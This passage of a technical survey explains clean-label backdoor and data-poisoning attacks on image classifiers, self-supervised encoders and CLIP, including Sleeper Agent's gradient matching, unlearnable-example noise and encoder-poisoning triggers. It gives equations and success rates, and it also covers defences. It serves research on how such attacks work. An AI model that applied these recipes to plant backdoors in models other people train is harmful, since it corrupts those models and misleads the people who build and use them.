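If the labels are correct, the network can recognise patched images from their ordinary features and largely ignore the patch. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. With wrong labels, 75 patched images were enough to plant a backdoor. When the researchers patched only images that already belonged to the intended class, the attack passed a 50% success rate for just one of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the class patched.

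The last-layer gradient from the previous section shows why. When an image $x$ carries the label $c$, a training step of size $\alpha$ changes the weights for that class by

$$\alpha\,\big(1-p_c(x)\big)\,f(x).$$

Suppose one feature equals 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise. If the network gives a patched bird a 99% probability of being a bird, the step raises the patch's weight by $0.01\alpha$. If the network gives it 20%, the step raises the weight by $0.8\alpha$, 80 times as much.

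Turner and colleagues therefore made their images harder to recognise before adding the patch. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, made small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained network. They limited the total size of these changes, which works out at typically about 5 out of 255 per colour value, and judged that every image they inspected still fitted its label. For five of the ten classes, poisoning 75 images this way, or 1.5% of the intended class, made the attack succeed on more than half of the test images from all the other classes.

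The training losses support the explanation. In a test with 300 altered pictures of cars, the network's loss on the patched images was low, but its loss on the same images without the patch stayed high throughout training, so the network was classifying these cars mainly by the patch.

Making an image hard to recognise is not enough by itself, though. A little random noise added to the poisons strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that heavy noise removes the ordinary features, so the network learns to use the patch only when those features are absent. At test time, however, the patch has to override a clear picture of another object. Pixel changes designed to mislead a network prepare it better for this, because they leave evidence for the wrong class that the patch has to outweigh during training.

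All of these poisons contain the trigger. A later version made the trigger fainter and repeated it in all four corners so that crops and flips could not remove it. This version needed at least 300 poisons. An attacker could still use the full-strength patch at test time, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint patch had worked more than 20% of the time.

### Matching the features of patched images

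Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the patch from the training images by adapting feature collision. Let $\tilde s$ be an image from the source class with the patch pasted on, and let $b$ be a base image from the intended class. The poison $z$ solves

$$\min_z\;\|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|^2\quad\text{where}\quad\|z-b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The condition on the right is the perturbation bound. When the feature extractor is frozen, the last layer learns almost the same thing from the poisoned image as it would from the patched image with the wrong label.

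A single poison of this kind would work only for one source image with the patch in one position. Saha and colleagues made many poisons together, repeatedly drawing new source images and patch positions, so that the poisons spread over the region of feature space where patched images lie.

Their main experiments used small subsets of ImageNet. For each of ten randomly chosen pairs of classes, they trained a new last layer on a frozen, pretrained AlexNet with 800 clean images per class. They added 100 poisons with a bound of 16, so one in nine images in the intended class was a poison. At test time, the patch covered less than 2% of the image and could appear anywhere in it.

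The poisoned classifiers still labelled 98.2% of clean test images correctly. They labelled 43.7% of patched source-class images correctly, compared with 98.7% for classifiers trained on clean data. Because there were only two classes, every misclassified patched image went to the attacker's target class, so the attack worked about 56% of the time.

For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional backdoor with visible patches and wrong labels. With 100 poisons, it reduced accuracy on patched images to 42.4%, almost the same as with the hidden version. So hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack when the extractor was frozen and known to the attacker. The perturbation bound also mattered little, since accuracy on patched images was 46.0% at a bound of 8 and 42.2% at 32. Patch size at test time mattered much more. Halving the patch's width raised accuracy to 63.0% and doubling it lowered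 accuracy to 11.8%, perhaps partly because a large patch can cover the object.

Saha and colleagues also tried classifiers with more classes, again training only the last layer. With 20 ImageNet classes and 400 poisons, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of patched images from a single source class. When they targeted images from all the other classes, the success rate was 30.7%, against 5% for random guessing. With all 1,000 classes and a single source class, the attack succeeded on 36% of patched images with 400 poisons and 63.4% with 1,000 poisons. A typical ImageNet class contains close to 1,000 photographs.

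The paper's plots show the decision boundary shifting until some of the patched images lie on the wrong side, much as in the dog-and-fish experiment. The attack weakened when the victim retrained more of the network. In a version that matched features from a lower layer, with all the convolutional layers frozen in both cases, accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim trained only the last layer and 64.6% when it trained the last three.

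In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) criticised the hidden-trigger attack for working only on hand-picked pairs of classes and for needing a fixed extractor known to the attacker. The original results contradict the first criticism, because hand-picked pairs gave an accuracy of 42.8% on patched images, nearly the same as random pairs. The second is better founded, because the attack succeeded about 4% of the time on average when Souri and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch on CIFAR-10.

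### How Sleeper Agent works

Sleeper Agent replaces feature collision with gradient matching. Instead of the loss on one mislabelled photograph, it uses the average loss over $K$ patched images $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_K$ from the source class:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathcal L\big(F(\tilde s_j,\theta),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big).$$

The attacker matches the poisons' combined gradient to the gradient of the loss for classifying patched images as the intended class. Training on the poisons then makes the network more likely to output that class for patched images, even though none of the poisons contains the patch.

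Averaging the gradients for different patched images helps the attack work on new photographs. Suppose a network has two weights and the gradients for two patched images are $(1,0.8)$ and $(1,-0.8)$. The first number is the same for both images, while the second depends on the photograph. The average gradient is $(1,0)$, so training on poisons whose gradient matches it changes only the first weight.

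Gradient matching alone succeeded on only 33.95% of patched CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18, a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16. Two additions raised this rate.

The first was to choose which images to alter. Souri and colleagues picked the images in the intended class with the largest gradients on the surrogate, and success rose to 63.49%. Images with large gradients are usually ones the network has not fitted well, so this choice resembles Turner and colleagues' method, except that Sleeper Agent looks for images that are already hard to classify instead of making them harder.

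Souri and colleagues' second addition was to retrain the surrogate periodically on the current poisons and then continue altering the images. A surrogate trained on clean data has different weights from a victim trained on poisoned data, so poisons designed on it may not work well on the victim. Retraining without the selection step raised the success rate from 33.95% to 59.42%, and combining retraining with selection raised it to 85.27%.

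They also measured the angle between the poisons' gradient and the attacker's gradient while victims trained, and found the two much better aligned when the poisons came from the full method. This partly supports the assumption in Geiping and colleagues' proposition that the alignment would last. The measurements do not show which features changed. The network might have developed a stronger response to the patch or linked an existing response to a new class.

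### Results on the full ImageNet

Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, training every layer of the victim from scratch. The training images did not contain the trigger, the budget was 0.05% and the bound was 16. The victims gave patched images from the source class the intended label 44% of the time with ResNet-18 and 41% with MobileNetV2. Each surrogate had the same architecture as its victim. The table shows how the ResNet-18 result varied with the conditions.

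| Condition | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Main setting | 44 |
| Surrogate not retrained | 22 |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 28 |
| Half the poison budget | 27.3 |
| Trigger 25 pixels wide instead of 30 | 38 |
| Trigger 45 pixels wide | 50.5 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1% of the time, so even the weakest of these results is a real effect. Retraining the surrogate doubled the success rate. If the paper's margins are standard errors, as they are in one of its CIFAR-10 tables, that difference is about 2.5 times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. The smaller differences among these results are less certain.

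A budget of 0.05% is about 640 images, although the paper's appendix gives 500. Either way, the attacker controls a large part of one ImageNet class. Spreading the poisons over all classes would ease this requirement, but Souri and colleagues tried it only on CIFAR-10. There, the attack's success rate fell from 85.27% to 41.90% at the same budget and recovered to 66.51% when they tripled the budget.

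### Did the backdoor reduce accuracy?

The poisoned ResNet-18 classified 67.84% of clean ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with the paper's figure of 69.76% for a clean ResNet-18. For MobileNetV2, the figures are 68.60% and 71.88%. It is unclear whether poisoning caused these gaps, because the paper does not say how the clean networks were trained. Souri and colleagues used downloaded pretrained networks to begin designing the poisons, but trained the poisoned networks with their own 80-epoch procedure. Only the poisoned figures have margins of error, which suggests that the clean ones may come from single downloaded networks. If so, the difference in training could fully explain both gaps.

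The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that poisoning reduces accuracy only slightly. Clean ResNet-18 networks reached 92.31% accuracy, and those poisoned at a budget of 1% reached 92.16%. A curator who checked only validation accuracy would probably not notice the difference.

### Variation between pairs of classes

The averages hide large differences between pairs of source and intended classes. Souri and colleagues report that the attack sometimes worked on almost every patched image and sometimes on few. One reason they give is that objects in some classes fill most of the picture and remain dominant when the patch is present.

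The paper does not list results for individual ImageNet pairs, but its CIFAR-10 figures give an idea of how much success varies. In 24 runs with randomly chosen patches and class pairs, success averaged 82.05% with a standard error of 5.80 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, most runs exceeded 95% but the average was 85.27%, so a minority of poor results must have lowered it. The 44% success rate on ImageNet could likewise combine pairs on which the attack nearly always works with pairs on which it mostly fails.

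The attack's success also depends on the victim's architecture. On CIFAR-10, poisons designed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded only about 30% of the time on MobileNetV2 and VGG11. Using several surrogates of other designs raised the average success rate to 53.6% across three victim architectures.

### Later work on choosing images

In the more recent backdoors described here, the trigger appears in the training images again and is designed to be stronger or harder to see. Several are based on the idea that some images make better poisons than others. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) lists three established ways to choose these images: the network's loss on an image, the size of its gradient, and the number of forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the network misclassifies an image it had classified correctly earlier in training.

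Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared these criteria on CIFAR-10, using a visible patch and a budget of 1%. The success rate was 37.24% with randomly chosen images, about 53% with images chosen by loss or gradient size, and 71.74% with images chosen by forgetting events. Their own method, which also favours images that the network mistakes for a variety of wrong classes, reached 82.13% in its best version.

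The advantage over random choice is large, but the comparison between the two best methods is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same random baseline scores 20.47% instead of 37.24%. Wu and colleagues also tested triggers that were present in the poisons, so the criteria may rank differently when the trigger is hidden.

Wu and colleagues applied their new selection method to Narcissus, an earlier attack that uses a surrogate model to optimise a faint trigger. Altering two of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gave a success rate of 96.12% for one target class. Their main experiments used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so this does not show that two images would be enough on ImageNet.

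### Later work on the trigger itself

Other researchers have changed the trigger instead of the choice of images. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) classify triggers by their effect on a clean network. A positive trigger moves an image towards the intended class, a negative one moves it away, and a neutral one, such as a small checkerboard patch, does neither. Their attack uses positive triggers, calculated separately for each image, so poisoning strengthens a response that the network would have had anyway. They tested it on TinyImageNet and three datasets of smaller images, and the poisoned images contained the trigger.

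Success rates are harder to interpret with a positive trigger because part of the rate comes from the trigger acting as an ordinary adversarial example, which can fool a network without any poisoning. The effect of poisoning is only the increase over the same trigger's success rate on a clean network. Huang, Li and their co-authors report that the clean-network rate is low.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, add one fixed pattern to every poison. The pattern is faint but present in the training images.

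Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied datasets enlarged with generated pictures. Their method adds the trigger to an image generator's internal representation partway through generation, and the remaining steps make the trigger less visible. They used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes with 100 photographs each and added four generated pictures per photograph. With 20% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 72.44% of the time.

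The researchers also tested whether people could see the trigger, which most of these papers do not do. Twenty participants tried to pick the poisoned image from groups of five. On the ImageNet subset they chose wrongly 80.43% of the time, close to the 80% expected from guessing. The participants had been told what triggers typically look like, so this is fairly good evidence that the poisons would pass a visual check.

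Xiang and colleagues adapt an idea from Turner and colleagues, arguing that such attacks work better when the trigger makes a clean network less confident about images from the intended class. On the ImageNet subset, the network's average confidence with existing triggers was 0.33 on photographs and 0.45 on generated pictures. This fits the strongest older attack's drop in success from 40.89% on photographs to 14.89% on generated pictures. However, the new attack succeeded far more often even though confidence was 0.38, higher than with the older triggers on photographs. Confidence therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and the number of poisoned images may explain some of it, because 20% of the enlarged class is 100 images, compared with 20 in the original class.

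The same small number of poisons affects their test of Sleeper Agent, which succeeded only 5.56% of the time on the photographs, compared with 3.39% for Turner and colleagues' attack. Souri and colleagues had altered hundreds of images in a dataset of 1.28 million, which gave the surrogate far more data to learn from. The low score is evidence that Sleeper Agent does poorly on very small datasets, but does not contradict the 44% on the full ImageNet.

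## Altering a whole dataset so that networks learn the wrong features

Unlike backdoors and targeted attacks, the strongest indiscriminate attacks slightly alter every training image while keeping its label. A network trained on such data fits the altered images almost perfectly but fails on unaltered ones. Researchers mostly present these methods as protection. People could alter their photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on pictures collected without permission would be useless.

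### Lowering the loss and raising it

Two papers from 2021 reached this result by opposite routes. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add noise that makes each image easier to classify:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\Delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where no pixel changes by more than ε. They trained a surrogate for a few steps, changed the noise to lower its loss, and repeated this until the surrogate made few errors. As with easily recognised images in backdoor attacks, if the noise already makes the network confident of the correct label, the picture has little left to teach it. The noise can differ for every image, or all images in a class can share one pattern.

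Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, make each image harder to classify. They take a surrogate with weights $\theta^*$, already trained on clean data, and look for the noise that most raises its loss:

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

A second version pushes every image towards a chosen wrong class $g(y_i)$, which is the same for all images in a class:

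$$\min_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

If $g$ pairs dogs with cats, every altered dog image contains features that the surrogate associates with cats, but its label is still "dog". A victim trained on these images learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", and later misclassifies normal cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found this pattern of errors in their victims. When they relabelled altered CIFAR-10 images with the classes that the surrogate assigned to them, accuracy on normal test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. So loss-raising noise contains real features of other classes.

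The two papers report conflicting results for noise designed to raise a network's loss. Huang, Ma and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, with different noise for each image, and concluded that it did not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues later used the same dataset, network design and perturbation bound, and got an accuracy of 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The groups optimised the noise differently, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

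### Accuracy on ImageNet

Fowl and colleagues altered the full ImageNet contest data, while Huang, Ma and colleagues used only its first 100 classes. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on normal images.

| Noise | Classes | Trained on clean data | Trained on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-raising, bound of 8 | 1,000 | 66.56 | 36.63 |
| Loss-raising towards a chosen class, bound of 8 | 1,000 | 66.56 | 1.45 |
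| Loss-lowering, different for each image | 100 | 60.42 | 12.20 |
| Loss-lowering, one pattern per class | 100 | 76.52 | 2.70 |

Even with a bound of 4, choosing which wrong class to target reduced accuracy on the full data to 3.57%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the plain version pushes images towards only a few classes, so its noise carries less information about the label.

The loss-lowering results are harder to compare. The per-image test had lower clean accuracy because it used only a fifth of the subset's training images. The paper gives a general bound of 8, but *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) used 16 for this subset, following the code that Huang, Ma and colleagues had released.

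### Noise as a shortcut

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what the opposite methods had in common. They took the noise added to CIFAR-10 images, gave it the images' labels, and trained a linear classifier on it alone. The classifier fitted 91.5% of the plain loss-raising noise and 100% of every other kind they tested, but only 49.9% of clean images. The noise was therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in pixel space could sort it by class. Yu and colleagues concluded that networks learn the noise as a shortcut and neglect the objects.

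Separable noise can be generated at random, without using any images or a surrogate model. Adding such noise to the training images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet subset from 79.7% to 11.0%. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, compared with more than seven hours for either of the 2021 methods.

They described linear separability as sufficient for the attack, but one of their own tests showed that the noise also has to survive ordinary augmentation. When neighbouring pixels did not share similar noise values, victim models trained with random crops and flips kept high accuracy.

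A small example shows how a shortcut can ruin accuracy. Suppose a network has to separate two classes and computes two features. The first, $o$, recognises the object and is 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other. The second, $s$, detects the noise and takes the same values in training. The score

$$4s+0.2\,o$$

classifies every training image correctly. Normal images have no added noise, but the detector may still respond weakly to accidental patterns, with $s$ at 0.1 or $-0.1$ at random. A normal image with $o=1$ then scores 0.6 or $-0.2$, so the network gets it wrong half the time, although $o$ still identifies the object perfectly.

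Noise can sharply reduce a network's accuracy without being linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule computes each pixel's value from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of this noise, a lower share than for clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached only 13.77% accuracy. A small convolutional network can separate this noise, so it may still be a nonlinear shortcut.

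Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that linear classifiers trained on altered CIFAR-10 images still reach over 30% accuracy on normal ones, while deep networks fall to about 10%. If the noise were only a linear shortcut, linear classifiers should suffer at least as much. They propose that the noise works by reducing the mutual information (how much one set of features reveals about another) between a network's features for clean and altered images. Across the methods they compared, larger reductions tended to accompany larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). This correlation doesn't show that the reduction causes the loss, and it partly restates the problem, because a network that relies on the noise will treat the clean and altered versions of an image differently.

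### Do useful features survive?

In the example with $o$ and $s$, a new last layer trained on clean images would restore accuracy by relying on $o$, but only if the extractor had learned $o$. To test whether extractors had learned features like $o$, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on altered data, froze the extractors, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, reached with each extractor at any point in its training.

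| Extractor trained on | CIFAR-10 | 100-class ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 35.97 | 3.64 |
| Loss-lowering noise, different for each image | 39.56 | 8.44 |
| Loss-lowering noise, one pattern per class | 34.09 | 7.88 |
| Loss-raising noise | 69.99 | 20.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the feature extractor trained on loss-raising noise learned many useful features, which kept improving during training while the network's own accuracy stayed below chance. Much of the damage was therefore in how the last layer used the features. This fits the relabelling result, since a network has to recognise cat features before it can mislabel them. Loss-lowering noise damaged the features themselves, leaving them about as useful as those of an untrained network.

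Sandoval-Segura and colleagues concluded that networks can often learn useful features from datasets altered this way. Of the 11 altered versions of CIFAR-10 they tested, six produced features that beat random ones by at least 10 percentage points. With some kinds of noise, including autoregressive noise, networks learned useful features early in training and lost them later.

The ImageNet results are less encouraging for repairing a model. Even with loss-raising noise, the new last layer reached only 20.22% accuracy, whereas a ResNet-18 trained normally on the clean subset reached 78.92%. This comparison exaggerates the damage to the features, because the new last layer was trained on only about 50 images per class. Measuring the exaggeration would require the same test on a cleanly trained extractor.

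The network's design also affects what it can still learn from the altered images. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 49.57% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 images that each had their own loss-lowering noise, compared with 37.40% from random weights.

### When only part of the dataset is altered

These methods lose most of their effect when some training images stay clean. Fowl and colleagues trained networks on a mix of clean ImageNet images and images with added noise that raises the loss, and compared them with networks trained on the clean images alone. The figures are again accuracies in per cent.

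| Altered share | Clean and altered images | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.95 | 64.65 |
| 50% | 61.20 | 62.79 |
| 80% | 54.24 | 53.48 |
| 90% | 47.81 | 45.18 |

Altering a fifth of ImageNet, more than 250,000 photographs, lowered the network's accuracy by less than three percentage points. An attacker who wanted to ruin a model would therefore have to control nearly all its data. The result is more favourable for a data owner, because the altered images contributed almost nothing to the victim's model. Huang, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with loss-lowering noise on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 86.85% with 80% of the images altered and 19.93% with all of them altered.

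The poisoned share of a class matters more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset, as it does in targeted attacks. When Yu and colleagues applied loss-lowering noise to every image in one CIFAR-10 class, the network recognised 2.4% of normal images from that class and 94.6% of those from the other nine.

Huang, Ma and colleagues tried this on photographs of 10,575 people, adding noise to all the training pictures of 50 of them. The trained network identified those 50 people in 16% of normal photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. The noise had kept it from linking their faces to their names, but it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs of them showed the same person, because it had learned good facial features from the unaltered pictures of the others.

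A newer method may do more harm when only some of the images are altered. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 69.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when half the training images were altered, compared with 91.16% when the network trained on the clean half alone. A victim who identified and discarded the altered images would therefore gain about 21 percentage points.

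### Adversarial training and image processing

In adversarial training, the victim keeps altering the training images to raise the network's current loss and trains on the results. The network learns to ignore small pixel changes, including the poisoner's noise. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.56% to 85.64% when the poisoner's noise was designed to lower the loss, and from 7.96% to 85.32% when it was designed to raise the loss.

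Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data, from 94.37% to 87.16%. The drop is much larger on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on normal images was 76.13% after ordinary training and 47.91% after adversarial training, without any poisoning.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise meant to defeat adversarial training by keeping the loss low even after the victim alters the images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then changed the settings of adversarial training and recovered 87.07% accuracy on those images. Adversarial training failed against a method that changes a single pixel drastically, because it prepares a network only for small changes.

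A cheaper remedy exploits the shortcut directly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the altered images and collected its weights in a matrix $W$, with one column per class. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same directions, then

$$x'=(I-QQ^{\mathsf T})\,x$$

removes from an image $x$ everything the linear classifier could use. With one loss-lowering pattern per class, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 14.49% to 89.98%. With loss-raising noise, which is different for each image, it reached only 14.74%.

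Ordinary augmentation helps less. Huang, Ma and colleagues used it to recover at most 58.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues tried blurring, added noise and image mixing against loss-raising noise, and recovered at most 15.86%.

### Pretrained and larger models

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned all the layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on altered CIFAR-10 images. With loss-lowering noise, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 16.42% for one trained from scratch and 84.10% for a pretrained one fine-tuned on clean images. Accuracy fell as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, which suggests that the pretrained features made the network rely less on the noise as a shortcut.

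Li and colleagues then designed noise to overcome this advantage. They add one class's noise to another class's picture and adjust the noise until a pretrained surrogate network outputs the noise's class, so the noise has to outweigh the object. This noise reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.40%. They also pretrained a network on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it on 100 others. Its accuracy was 24.22% with the new noise and 51.98% with the older loss-lowering noise, but without a figure for clean images, it is unclear how much either noise reduced accuracy.

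JPEG compression removed the new noise only at the harshest setting, quality 10 out of 100. The pretrained network then reached 68.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 73.95% it achieved on clean images compressed to the same quality. At quality 20, it reached only 27.48%. The older loss-lowering noise was much less resistant to compression, and accuracy was 68.22% even at quality 90.

Pretraining may protect larger models too. Li and colleagues found that pretrained vision transformers resisted most of the older methods better than convolutional networks did, and kept over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against one of them. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large models combining vision and language may also resist existing methods, because of their extensive training and greater capacity. Capacity alone probably does not explain the resistance, since Zhu, Miao and colleagues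 found that the noise damaged deeper networks more than shallow ones.

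## Poisoning encoders trained without class labels

Many large vision models learn from unlabelled photographs or from photographs with captions. Their makers release the feature extractor, usually called an encoder, and other people build classifiers on it. Someone who poisons the encoder's training data can only influence where the encoder places images in feature space, and has no control over those classifiers.

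### How an encoder learns without labels

At each training step, contrastive learning makes two views of every image in a batch by random cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring. It trains the encoder to produce similar features for two views of the same image and different features for views of different images. To do this well, the encoder has to respond to whatever the two views of an image share, which is usually the object. Some related methods, such as BYOL, make the features of matching views similar without directly making those of different images differ.

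CLIP, which learns from captioned images, has one encoder for images and another for text. As *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes, training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. For $N$ pairs with image features $z^x_j$ and caption features $z^t_j$, the image half of the loss is proportional to

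$$-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where sim measures how similar two lists of features are and $\tau$ is a scale learned in training. The other half does the same for each caption. Suppose a batch has two pairs, $\tau$ is 0.1, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other. The fraction is then about 0.73. If training changes the similarities to 0.5 and 0, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss almost disappears.

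People can use CLIP as a classifier without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. They write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding. They can also train a new last layer, called a linear probe, on the frozen image encoder.

### What clean-label can mean here

Unlabelled images have no labels to falsify, so the nearest equivalent of a clean-label poison is an altered photograph that looks ordinary and still shows the same object. The attacker still has an intended class and alters photographs of it.

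With image-caption pairs, the caption takes the place of the label. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack clean-label if the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the intended class. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which studies systems that retrieve image-text pairs, requires only that a person would find the image and its text consistent, so the attacker may create both. Many attacks on CLIP meet neither definition. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), for example, all but one of the attacks replace the original captions with captions for the intended class.

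### A patch on half the photographs of one class

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a backdoor on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They chose a target class, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a small coloured square at a random position on half of its photographs, about 650 images or 0.5% of the training set. After training an encoder on all the images without labels, they froze it and trained a new last layer on a small set of clean, labelled photographs.

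They compared several training methods. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF match different views of an image. Two older methods work differently: Jigsaw predicts how shuffled pieces of an image fit together, and RotNet predicts how far an image has been rotated. The table gives averages over ten pairs of intended class and patch, with 10% of the labels used to train the last layer. A false positive is an image from another class that the classifier puts in the intended class.

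| Training method | Accuracy on normal images (%) | False positives without the patch | False positives with the patch | False positives with the patch, clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 61.6 | 21.0 | 605.9 | 18.9 |
| BYOL | 72.7 | 16.5 | 1,872.2 | 16.9 |
| MSF | 68.4 | 16.5 | 1,491.4 | 14.2 |
| Jigsaw | 35.1 | 37.2 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| RotNet | 40.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 | 35.4 |

The patch caused about 38% of the 4,950 validation images from other classes to be misclassified as the intended class with BYOL, and about 12% with MoCo v2. Accuracy on normal images was within about a percentage point of clean encoders' accuracy. The results varied widely between classes. In a version with 1% of the labels, BYOL produced 289 false positives when the intended class was vacuum cleaners and 3,682 when it was gas masks. Each class had its own patch, so either the class or the patch could explain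 the difference.

The sixth method, the masked autoencoder, learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The patch raised its false positives only to 82, compared with 13 for a clean encoder. It may be more resistant because it does not learn by matching views of an image, but the researchers also fine-tuned all its layers, which they did not do for the other methods.

The attack was weaker on the full ImageNet contest data. Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler photograph, or 0.1% of the dataset, and trained with MoCo v2. The patch produced 1,013 false positives among nearly 50,000 validation images from other classes, compared with 52 for a clean encoder. This count understates the damage, because many patched images were misclassified as other dog breeds. The encoder had apparently placed these images among dogs in its feature space, and the last layer then separated them by breed.

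These poisons still show the right animal, but the patch is plainly visible, so they are not clean-label in this report's sense. The researchers argue that nobody looks at the training images. They mention an encoder trained on a billion random public Instagram images, which no one could have inspected one by one.

### Why the trigger becomes a shared feature

A patch looks the same in both views unless cropping removes it, so the encoder can easily match the views by detecting the patch. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder also learns to associate it with them.

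Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, express this in a simplified model. Suppose the features of a poisoned image $x_*$ are a mixture of the features of the original image $x$ and those of the trigger $r$:

$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r).$$

If a plus sign marks the second view, the similarity that training tries to raise is

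$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+)=(1-\alpha)^2f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big].$$

The first two terms match the object with itself and the trigger with itself. The bracket matches the trigger with the object, so training moves the trigger's features towards the intended class. The two products in the bracket carry half the total weight when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only 18% when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.9. A trigger that is very faint or that obscures the object therefore has little effect.

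Li, Pang and colleagues found that as they strengthened the trigger on CIFAR-10, triggered images first moved in among images of the intended class and then away again. The attack success rate rose and fell with some delay. With a supervised backdoor, success stayed near 100% as the trigger grew stronger, because labels tie the trigger directly to the class.

Saha and colleagues tested whether the attack needs the trigger in both views of a poisoned image. When they let the trigger appear in only one view, MoCo v2 averaged 52 false positives instead of 461. They concluded that the attack probably does not depend on matching a view with the trigger to one without it.

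A newer attack does depend on such a match. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) combine a photograph of the intended class and a patched photograph of something else in one picture, so that random cropping can produce one view with the patch and another with the intended object. This attack succeeded 84.8% of the time with MoCo v2. The result is compatible with Saha and colleagues' one-view test, because there the dog was in both pictures and the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. In the combined picture, the two crops may have no object in common, and the encoder can then match them only by giving the patched scene features similar to those of the intended class.

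### Triggers that are harder to see

Li, Pang and colleagues replaced the patch with a faint repeating pattern in the image's colours, spread over the whole picture so that cropping could not remove it. They added it only to photographs of the intended class. Their attack is the closest to clean-label of the attacks on unlabelled images described here. With 1% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded on CIFAR-10 in 62% to 85% of attempts, depending on the training method. The 99% success rate that the paper highlights required a much stronger pattern at test time than in the poisoned training images.

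Li, Pang and colleagues tested this pattern and the visible patch on 100-class subsets of ImageNet. Chen and colleagues did the same and got opposite results. The figures are success rates in per cent.

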